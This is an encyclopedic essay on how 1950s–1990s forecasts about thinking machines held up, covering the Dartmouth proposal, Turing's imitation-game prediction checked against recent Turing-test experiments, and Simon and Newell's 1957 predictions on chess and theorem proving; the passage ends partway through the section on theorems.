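# Forecasts of machine thinking from the 1950s to the 1990s, and how they held up

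## What counted as a thinking machine, and how a forecast can be checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as proving a theorem or holding a conversation. From the field's beginnings in the 1950s, scientists, critics, official committees and journalists made firm statements about its future. Some gave dates by which machines would think, while others said that machines never would, or that years of work had achieved very little. Nine of the best-documented cases run from Alan Turing's forecast of 1950 to Ray Kurzweil's of 1999, and by late 2026 enough time has passed to check most of them.

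Forecasters did not agree on what a thinking machine was. Some meant a program that could win at chess, others meant one that could pass for a person in typed conversation, and a few meant a machine that could match an adult at every kind of intellectual work. Checking a forecast has to start from what the forecaster meant and what computers could do at the time.

### Computers and ideas in the early 1950s

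Edmund Berkeley called the new electronic computers "giant brains" in the title of a 1949 book. He was impressed by their arithmetic. ENIAC, one of the first, could multiply ten-digit numbers 500 times a second, and from this Berkeley went on to imagine machines that would work as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. In *AI: great expectations*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1988) used the book as an early example of hopes that went beyond the evidence. Early computers had very little memory by later standards. The IBM 701, the first mass-produced general-purpose computer, held 73,728 bits, according to *AI prediction case study 1*, an online version of work by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh. That is enough for some 9,000 characters, or about four typed pages.

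Very few programs did anything that looked like reasoning. John McCarthy, a mathematician who organised a summer meeting on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College in 1956, recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that only two parties there had results from running programs. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had the Logic Theorist, which looked for proofs in mathematical logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). Ross Ashby, a British visitor, described his homeostat, an electromechanical device of four linked units, each with a magnetic needle. Whenever a needle swung against its stop, the device switched its own connections, repeating this until all the needles came to rest. Notes from his talk, quoted in Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, list two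 problems: the homeostat kept no memory of earlier solutions, and the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of units.

Researchers had two main ideas about how to do better. In symbolic AI, a programmer writes down facts as strings of symbols, along with explicit rules for deriving new strings from old ones. For example, a rule can derive "Moby is a mammal" from "all whales are mammals" and "Moby is a whale". But the number of possible sequences of steps grows rapidly as proofs get longer. If ten rules apply at every step, there are ten billion possible ten-step sequences. This growth, called the combinatorial explosion, soon makes it impossible for any computer to search every sequence. Newell, Shaw and Simon instead used heuristic search, which skips most of the possibilities by following rules of thumb.

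A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections rather than in written rules of that kind. One such unit, the ADALINE, which Bernard Widrow of Stanford described in 1962, had 16 inputs, x₁ to x₁₆, each with an adjustable weight, w₁ to w₁₆. Its output depended on whether the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ passed a threshold. A trainer presents examples, and a learning procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, without anyone telling the unit what to look for.

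Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, compared these approaches in 1963, in remarks that Luke Muehlhauser (2016) collected in a study of past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Shannon expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years. He expected little that was spectacular from neural networks over a similar period unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. Simulated networks had at most a few thousand neurons, while the estimate he used for the brain was ten billion. Much of the field also favoured symbolic methods. Marvin Minsky, who had built a machine to simulate learning in nerve nets, switched to them after the summer of 1956. However, the large language models behind today's chat systems are neural networks, trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A critic could therefore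 have been right about symbolic AI in 1965 without showing anything about the machines of 2026.

### The Dartmouth proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" first appeared in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), the funding request for the 1956 meeting. In it, McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped to design the IBM 701, proposed that ten men work for two months. They conjectured that people can "in principle" describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. Their agenda included both symbolic and neural approaches. In a single sentence, they forecast "a significant advance" on some of these problems, provided that a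 well-chosen team of scientists spent a summer working on them together.

The Dartmouth proposal forecast an advance on at least one of its listed problems by September, not a thinking machine. The list describes what the four proposers wanted to study, and their conjecture that a machine could simulate intelligence has no date.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded that the plan would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. Its proposers were as close to experts as anyone could be in a field that did not yet exist. They had broken the problem into parts and knew that trying every possible answer in turn was hopeless. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly trained people had been able to do, and there was no strong reason to suspect that an ordinary English sentence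 would be much harder. McCarthy had also heard of a successful summer study on a defence topic at the RAND Corporation, and thought that full-time work might bring similar success in AI.

Some people still had doubts. Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation offered $7,500 of the $13,500 requested and called the project "a modest gamble" in a letter now at the Rockefeller Archive Center. Julian Bigelow, one of the participants, was not very optimistic in August 1956 about how good thinking machines could be in a few years. The proposal's weakest point was probably its treatment of hardware. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledged that existing computers might be too slow and too small, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" and blamed the lack of good programs. Good programs alone would not have made up for the slow hardware. Brooks estimated in 2025 that a ten-cent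 chip multiplies about 100,000 times faster than the large computers of Berkeley's day, and that the machines that now transcribe and translate are another million times faster.

Most guests at Dartmouth stayed briefly, and only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, a young researcher interested in probability, remained for the whole eight weeks. In *The Dartmouth Conference* McCarthy remembered "no real joint work" and a "meager direct scientific result", although a program for proving theorems in geometry and the programming language Lisp both owed something to that summer. The forecast failed as a plain promise, but it was conditional on a selected group working together for a summer. Because the group never did, the forecast was not properly tested.

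*AI prediction case study 1* is harsher, calling the predictions "very wrong" and saying that nobody had completed any of the listed tasks "even today". Completing the tasks is a stricter criterion than the one the proposers set themselves. The verdict is also dated, because by 2022 large language models could write college-level essays and computer programs and pass graduate school entrance examinations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* records.

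### Three kinds of statement

A dated forecast is a claim that a stated achievement will come by a stated time. A clear example is Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Its success criterion, meaning the observable result that would make the forecast true, is a program holding the title. Because the forecast was dated, a program that first won the title in 1970 would not have made Simon right.

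A limit claim is a claim that machines, or one way of building them, cannot pass a certain point. It usually has no date, so it is easier to refute than to confirm. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that translation takes intuition, because the elements of two languages do not match one to one, and that computers cannot have intuition. One computer that translated well would refute his claim about translation, but no number of failed programs could prove it conclusively.

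Assessing a claim about the limits of AI also requires working out exactly what it rules out. Armstrong and colleagues discuss an argument that there can be no universal intelligence, one that outperforms all others in every circumstance. Even if that is true, a program could still do better than any human being in every situation a human being will ever meet, so the argument is almost useless for forecasting.

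A progress verdict is a judgement on how much a field has achieved so far. Shannon gave one in 1963, when he called the results of machine translation "only mediocre". He was right if the programs of that year translated poorly and made frequent errors, regardless of how well later software translates. Readers often misread a verdict like this as a forecast of failure. Shannon thought the next step in translation was formidable and likely to take time, but Muehlhauser found him generally optimistic about future progress.

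Whether a machine that performs well also thinks is a separate question, and *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), shows why no test of performance can settle it to everyone's satisfaction. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols that come in with symbols to hand back. People outside take the incoming symbols for questions and his replies for answers. He supposed the rules to be so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers, even though he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he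 could memorise all of it and still not know what a single symbol meant. Whichever side is right, Searle granted the program perfect performance from the start, so how well a machine converses is not evidence for or against his conclusion.

### Rules for judging

A fair check uses the forecaster's words at the time, not later explanations of them. If the success criterion is vague, as with "a significant advance", the checker should work out which readings make the forecast true and which make it false, rather than pick the most flattering or the most damaging. A dated forecast is wrong if the achievement arrives thirty years late, even if the forecaster had the direction right. Any conditions the forecaster attached are also part of the forecast. The same standards apply to sceptics, so a critic who said "never" was still wrong if the machine arrived late.

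Whether a forecast was reasonable depends on what people knew at the time, not on whether it came true. In Brooks's view, the automatic stenographers and translators that Berkeley forecast had arrived by 2025, but the automatic psychiatrists had not. Berkeley, however, based his forecast on the speed of multiplication, decades before most of the necessary research was done, and had no real way of knowing whether or when such machines would come. The Dartmouth proposers had better grounds for their forecast, but it was less successful.

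Hindsight bias makes this second judgement difficult. People who know how events turned out tend to believe that the outcome was inevitable and that those involved should have seen it coming. Baruch Fischhoff published a study of this effect in 1975. People also misremember their own wrong predictions as right ones, so *AI prediction case study 1* recommends relying only on the prediction as written at the time. Being aware of hindsight bias does not remove it. Muehlhauser admired a sceptical report on AI from 1965, but conceded that he would never know how it reads to someone who has not seen the next fifty years. Memory is unreliable on small points too. McCarthy, who warned his readers that he was writing without looking at documents, recalled asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000, but the figure in the archive is $13,500.

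Famous quotations need similar caution. Writers often cite Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser checked the full passage and found that Simon had begun the sentence with "technologically" and, in the next one, had listed work in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, including services that depend on meeting face to face. Minsky denied ever making the most notorious forecast attributed to him, which a magazine printed in 1970.

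Specialists can also misreport forecasts. In 1988 Brooks wrote that a Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that computer programming would be obsolete by 1963, because users would converse in English with neural networks. He looked up the professor's paper again in 2025. The passage he thought he must have had in mind gives no date for the end of programming. The professor, Widrow, had written that people would teach his new type of computer in "the language of men, not with machine language", and Brooks had taken this to mean conversation in English. Brooks admitted that he had overstated the claim while criticising it as an overstatement.

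## Turing's 1950 forecast for the imitation game

In 1950 Alan Turing, a mathematician at Manchester University, was writing programs for one of the first working computers. That October the philosophy journal *Mind* published his paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which contains the earliest of the nine forecasts. Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a question about the imitation game.

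In the first version of the imitation game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who asks them typed questions to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man replaces the woman, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human. Most people now call this version the Turing test.

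Typing hides the players' voices and appearance, but the interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and an addition. The answer to the addition comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy was to answer as a person naturally would, which seems to have included being slow and making mistakes.

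### Two forecasts

Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time", or around 2000, it would be possible to program computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage to play the game well. After five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the machine.

Turing's forecast has a date and an unusually exact but modest criterion for success. An interrogator who tosses a coin is right half the time, and a machine could fulfil the forecast even if interrogators identified it in seven games out of ten. Later writers often quote the forecast more loosely. Armstrong and colleagues describe it in one place as a 30 per cent pass rate by 2000 and in another as a forecast that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2000, which is a stronger claim than Turing made. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and the 70 per cent belong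 to his prediction for the end of the century, not to his standard for passing, which was whether the interrogator goes wrong as often with the machine as with the man who imitates a woman.

Turing's second forecast was that, by the end of the century, the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". A machine could meet the 70 per cent criterion without this change in opinion, so the two forecasts need separate checks.

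Turing presented both forecasts as conjectures. He admitted having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and wrote that the only satisfactory support would be to wait until the end of the century and do the experiment.

### Storage, speed and sixty programmers

Turing had rough arguments for his numbers. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favored the low end and supposed that people use most of that capacity to remember what they have seen, so he would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits.

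The 10⁹ bits in Turing's forecast equal 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times what the Manchester computer held (some 165,000 bits). Turing thought that 10⁷ bits were already practicable with the techniques of 1950, which left engineers fifty years to achieve a further hundredfold increase, and they achieved it early. Ordinary personal computers had 125-megabyte hard disks by the early 1990s and about that much working memory by around 2000. Turing saw no need for faster machines, because some electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than the nerve cells they corresponded to.

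Turing considered writing the program the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so one person would need a million working days to fill a store of 10⁹ digits. Sixty people would each have to work 333 days a year for fifty years. The arithmetic therefore supports his estimate that about sixty workers might finish the job in that time, provided they took few holidays and, as he added, "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The estimate leaves no time for finding and correcting errors. It also assumes that the workers already know what to write, although nobody could state the rules by which people hold a conversation.

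Turing wanted a quicker method and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the first program would be short. An experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, but expected the process to go faster because the experimenter could trace a weakness to its cause.

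Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal less likely. Turing saw that this is a slow way to pass on information, because the pupil learns at most one small fact from each signal. He therefore wanted the teacher to also be able to give the machine orders in a symbolic language. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil.

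Turing's idea of a child machine was closer to what happened than his idea of sixty programmers. The programs that eventually did well at the game were large language models, which learn from examples and whose makers only partly understand how they work. Turing underestimated the amount of teaching required. He assumed it would take about as much work as educating a human child, but language models train on far more text than any child could hear or read.

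### The 1952 remark

Two years later Turing took part in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC recorded it on 10 January and broadcast it twice that month. Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance in the game with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said it would take at least a hundred years.

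Turing's two dates, 2000 and 2052 or later, are for different achievements, so the second does not necessarily revise the first. In 1950 he gave the interrogator five minutes, assumed an average one, and required the machine to fool the interrogator in only three games out of ten. Newman's match had no such limits, and a determined questioner with unlimited time can return to every weak answer. A machine could meet the first standard decades before it had a real chance of meeting the second. The later remark is closer to the stricter test for which the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the date 2029.

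Another possible explanation is that Turing had become more cautious. In 1950 he thought that computers probably did not need to be faster. In the 1952 discussion, quoted in Jack Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004), Newman objected that a program is no use if it takes thousands of millions of years to run, and Turing replied that the time factor would involve "all the real technical difficulty". The two texts are consistent with both explanations. In either case, the forecast for 2000 has to be judged by its 1950 wording.

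### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

From 1991 the Loebner Prize was a yearly contest in which programs tried to fool a panel of expert judges. The organisers awarded minor prizes every year. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they reserved the grand prize for a program that could be said to have passed robustly, and they had never awarded it when the contest ended in 2020. Expert judges are harder to fool than average interrogators, and a robust pass is more than Turing forecast. A program of 2000 might therefore have met his criterion without winning the grand prize, but the contest's record gives no sign that one did.

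The first widely reported claim of success came in June 2014, at an event the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London. After five-minute conversations, ten of thirty judges, or 33 per cent, believed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was human. The organisers took 30 per cent as the pass mark and announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

Critics objected to Goostman's character, a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, because it gave judges a reason to excuse bad grammar, ignorance and changes of subject. The sample was also very small, and the figure would have been below 30 per cent if two of the ten judges who were fooled had decided differently. Turing did not rule out playing a child, so the event is weak evidence that a program met his criterion in 2014, but it is not evidence that one met it in 2000.

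### The experiments of Jones and Bergen

Better evidence came with large language models. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment with 500 paid participants. Each interrogator talked for up to five minutes to one witness, either a person or a program, and then judged whether the witness was human. The programs included OpenAI's language model GPT-4, instructed to play a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and did not take the game very seriously. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of games and real people human in 67 per cent.

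Jones and Bergen also entered ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA looks for keywords in a message and turns the message into a reply by fixed rules, without any model of what the words mean. Interrogators who could not tell it from a person would have been guessing or not paying attention, but they judged it human in only 22 per cent of games.

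A single-witness test is easier for the machine, because the interrogator has no real person to compare it with. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen returned to Turing's three-player arrangement. Interrogators exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and had to pick the human after five minutes. The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games. Some of the language models received background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

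In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a third study to answer the complaint that five minutes is too short for the test. They recruited 205 new participants, who had to talk for fifteen minutes, and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

### From win rates to Turing's threshold

Jones and Bergen report how often interrogators picked the program, while Turing forecast how often they would be right. In the three-player game, the interrogator must pick one of the two witnesses, so if the program wins a share *w* of games, the interrogator is right in the remaining 1 − *w*. Turing's limit of 70 per cent right identifications therefore means a win rate of at least 30 per cent for the program.

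| Program | Time | Interrogators picked the program | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 min | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 min | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 min | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 min | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 5 min | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 min | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 min | 59% | 41% |
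| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 min | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 15 min | 17% | 83% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did far better than Turing's forecast required, as interrogators made the right identification less than half the time. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B met the 70 per cent criterion overall, although both narrowly missed it among the students.

The single-witness experiment of 2024 needs a different calculation, because interrogators can also be wrong about real people. They were right about 67 per cent of the people and 46 per cent of the GPT-4 witnesses. If half the witnesses are human, that averages 56.5 per cent, well within Turing's limit. The same calculation for ELIZA gives 72.5 per cent, which is above the limit.

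ELIZA came close to the 30 per cent threshold in the three-player game too. Among the online participants it won 20 of 73 five-minute games, and two more wins would have taken it past 30 per cent. The threshold is low if a keyword program from the 1960s can almost reach it. ELIZA might not have come as close in 2000, however, because some interrogators picked it as the human for being too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI, and they had learned to expect politeness from the chat systems of the 2020s. In the same experiment GPT-4.5 with its persona won three times as often as ELIZA, so inattentive interrogators cannot explain GPT-4.5's result.

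### Imitation, gullibility and five minutes

Many critics accept these figures but doubt that they show intelligence. The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages in just over four minutes. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning of the sort Turing had imagined. Most interrogators made small talk, and the reasons they gave for their verdicts were often spelling, tone or a gut feeling. The persona made a large difference, which suggests that style mattered a lot. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) makes the related objection that the classical test captures only a narrow slice of natural conversation.

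The transcripts also contained clues that the interrogators missed. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had computer programs pick out the conversation between two people in each of 557 of the longer pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, was right in 89 per cent of cases, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 in 78 per cent. The original interrogators had been right in 55 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the programs, because the best of them were newer than the models they were judging and might have been trained on text by those models.

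The length of the test seems to matter less than the critics expected. In the fifteen-minute study, interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages and became better at identifying ELIZA, but they still could not reliably identify the language models. Hager and colleagues found no simple relation between conversation length and judges' accuracy. Fifteen minutes is still far from the open-ended match of the 1952 discussion. Jones and Bergen suggest trying tests of an hour or more, expert interrogators and rewards for correct judgments.

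Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised an older objection in 1956. In principle, a machine could hold a table with a suitable reply to every possible conversation of a given length. It would pass the test by looking up answers, and few people would say that it was thinking. Copeland replies that the table would be too large for any real computer. He argues that Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking in the actual world, not as a definition. If he is right, a machine that could not be built is not a counterexample to Turing's criterion.

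These objections concern whether a machine that plays well is intelligent, and have very little bearing on the forecast. Turing specified an average interrogator and five minutes, so the gullibility of average people over five minutes is part of what he was predicting. Giving the machine a persona is also consistent with the forecast, because he predicted that people would be able to program computers to play the game well, and instructions on how to behave are part of the programming. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken conversations were right about 73 per cent of the time. But critics cannot hold the forecast to this harder medium, because Turing chose typing so that voices would not give players away.

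### Grading the parts

**Hardware.** Turing was right that computers with 10⁹ bits of storage would exist by 2000, but nothing so far suggests that 10⁹ bits are enough. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or about 6,500 times Turing's figure. A much smaller program might play the imitation game as well, but nobody has demonstrated one under Turing's conditions.

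Turing's estimate of the speed needed was less accurate. The model performs roughly one multiplication per weight for every word or part of a word it produces. At ENIAC's speed of a few hundred multiplications a second, producing a single word would take decades. Turing's storage figure was a good forecast of what engineers would build but, on present evidence, far below what the game requires.

Turing's forecast for 2000 failed. In the first experiment by Jones and Bergen, in 2023, the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in about half its games, compared with 66 per cent for real people. This is the earliest solid evidence that a program met the 70 per cent criterion, though each interrogator questioned only one witness. The evidence from the three-player game dates from 2025. Meeting the criterion thus took 73 to 75 years, not the "about fifty" that Turing forecast. Accepting the Goostman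 result would reduce the delay to fourteen years, which is still more than "about fifty" allows.

Programs have met the success criterion in Turing's forecast by a wide margin and in several groups of participants. They have also met the stricter standard that Jones and Bergen prefer, under which interrogators must do no better than chance. The evidence is less direct for Turing's own standard for passing, which requires a comparison with games in which a man imitates a woman. Jones and Bergen did not include such games.

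Turing's second forecast was that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. A proper check would need an opinion poll, although Turing had called it absurd to settle whether machines think by a Gallup poll. Without one, the best evidence is the published debate, where his forecast did badly because educated people still dispute that machines think. John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding, and philosophers were still arguing about it long after 2000. People do say that a slow computer is thinking, and nobody corrects them, but that is a figure of speech and not the change of opinion Turing forecast. In 2026, when programs that pass his test were in wide use, Jones and Bergen still described the link between the test and intelligence as the most controversial question about it.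 Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

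## Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions of 1957

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell gave their forecasts ten years to come true, compared with about fifty for Turing's. Simon presented them on 14 November 1957 at a Pittsburgh banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to plan production, stocks and transport. He taught in the city, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and had prepared the talk with Newell, who worked at Carnegie and at the RAND Corporation. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the printed version, describes the arrangement with a line from Genesis: "The voice is Jacob's voice, but the hands are the hands of Esau."

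The talk contained four predictions for the next ten years, so their deadline was November 1967:

1. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Psychologists would state most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

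Simon also told his audience that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He added, without giving a date, that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This forecast is much harder to check than the four predictions. Muehlhauser found it unclear what Simon meant, though it sounded to him like an expectation of very general AI within a few decades.

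### The programs behind the predictions

Simon began by saying that the methods of his listeners' field worked only on well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known calculation. Most decisions in an organisation are not like that. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, to use his example, is looking for words, not numbers. Simon claimed that heuristic search would let computers handle such ill-structured problems as well.

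Simon warned that examples of successful programs were "still very few". His list, reprinted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, includes a program by Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several were programmed with the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, which "a competent judge" had told Simon was aesthetically interesting.

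Simon's best evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program he, Newell and Cliff Shaw had designed to find proofs in elementary logic. In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), they explained that they wanted to learn how people solve difficult problems. They tested the program on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Simon later said he chose the book because it happened to be on his shelf.

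The program started from the theorem it had to prove and first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would turn into it by substitution. For example, one axiom of *Principia* states that "A or A" implies A. Replacing A with "not-p" shows that "not-p or not-p" implies not-p. In *Principia*, "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be written as "p implies not-p". This gives the theorem that if p implies not-p, then not-p.

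When substitution failed, the Logic Theorist worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. To prove "A implies C", it could use a known theorem "A implies B" and try to prove "B implies C". The program listed each new goal and tried the same methods on it. It compared simple features of the formulas, such as the number of variables, to skip theorems that were unlikely to help. These shortcuts saved much searching, but they could also cause the program to miss a proof.

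The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. In most of the other cases, it ran out of time or memory. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the one in the book, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Its designers wrote a short article with the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish it, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*.

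This was an impressive start, but all 52 theorems were already known and were among the easiest in the book. Heuristic search was also not the best way to prove them. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used a complete, mechanical procedure for this kind of logic, and it proved all of these theorems and many more within minutes. Claude Shannon pointed out in 1963 that such procedures do not exist for every class of problems, so heuristics might still have been necessary for harder mathematics, but in 1957 Simon had no program that had made progress there.

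### Chess from Mac Hack to Deep Blue

The chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon played badly. Simon admitted in a magazine interview with Doug Stewart that a ten-year-old had beaten it, but added that the child was "a pretty bright one". The Chess Programming Wiki's page *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who had read about the program and laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess".

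The strongest program at the deadline was Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1967 it became the first program to win a tournament game against a person. It used rules of thumb to select plausible moves and examined only those, much as Simon had recommended. It played at the level of an ordinary club player, far below a master and further still below the world champion, so the prediction about chess had failed.

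Other researchers still expected rapid progress. In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet John McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and several of McCarthy's colleagues later joined the bet. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, a Northwestern University program, in Toronto, with three wins, one draw and one loss.

Levy was right about the ten years but wrong about the longer term. In 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". He also doubted that a program would become an International Master, one rank below grandmaster, before the end of the century. He changed his mind after the match, and Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* takes its title from what he told an interviewer in 1979. In 1988 Deep Thought, a program from Carnegie Mellon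 University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament, and the next year it beat Levy four games to none.

Some of Deep Thought's designers moved to IBM and built Deep Blue. In February 1996 it won its first game against Garry Kasparov, the strongest player in the world, but lost the match 4–2, as Horgan reported in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½.

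It is debatable whether this made a computer the world champion, since the match was not for the title. Crocker (1997), in *Re*, a message to an internet mailing list, argued that Deep Blue would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds because IBM had tuned it to beat one particular opponent. But the world championship is a contest between people, and Simon and Newell had allowed for rules that keep computers out, so beating the best human player in a match is a reasonable substitute for the title. By that standard, a computer succeeded nearly forty years after the talk and thirty years after the deadline.

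Deep Blue won by a different method from the one Simon had expected. With about 20 possible moves at each turn, a player faces 400 positions after the opponent's reply and 8,000 after one more move. Simon wanted programs to cope with this as people do, by recognising the few moves worth examining. In the 1960s he and George Baylor wrote MATER, which looked for forced checkmates and never considered more than 100 possibilities. It found most of the famous combinations they tried it on. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts his two chess programs with stronger ones, such as Deep Thought, that used massive computing power to make up for a lack of chess knowledge.

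Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes it had for an average move, about 180 million times as many as the hundred or so that Simon thought a grandmaster examined. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan concluded that Deep Blue had won by brute calculation, but Simon disagreed. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) presents both views.

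Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue had only doubled its speed between the two matches. It searched perhaps four or five continuations at each step, so looking one step further ahead took four or five times as much work, and doubling the speed added at most about half a step. But grandmasters had noticed a change in the quality of its play. Simon and Munakata attributed most of the improvement to better chess knowledge: a large library of openings, more accurate estimates of which side is ahead, and the ability to adjust a piece's value to the position. A bishop, for example, may be worth more with one pattern of pawns than with another.

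Simon and Munakata's argument explains well why Deep Blue was better in 1997 than in 1996. It does not show that the machine could have won without examining billions of positions. They wrote that Deep Blue's basic strategy was "not meant to imitate a human". Simon was right that speed needs knowledge, but in 1957 he had expected knowledge and selective search to succeed long before such speed was available.

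Simon and Munakata were more accurate about what would come next. They expected pattern recognition gradually to replace brute-force search, and thought programs would have to learn the patterns themselves because people could not write them all down. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. AlphaZero still examined tens of thousands of positions a second, so it did not play like a person either.

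### Theorems that computers helped to prove or found

The prediction that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" requires, on a strict reading, that the computer come up with the statement as well as the proof. The best candidate before November 1967 is a lemma, or auxiliary theorem, about a type of algebraic structure called a modular lattice. A program called SAM produced it in 1966. The lemma was new and answered an open question, but few mathematicians would call it important, and SAM found it while working with a human user.

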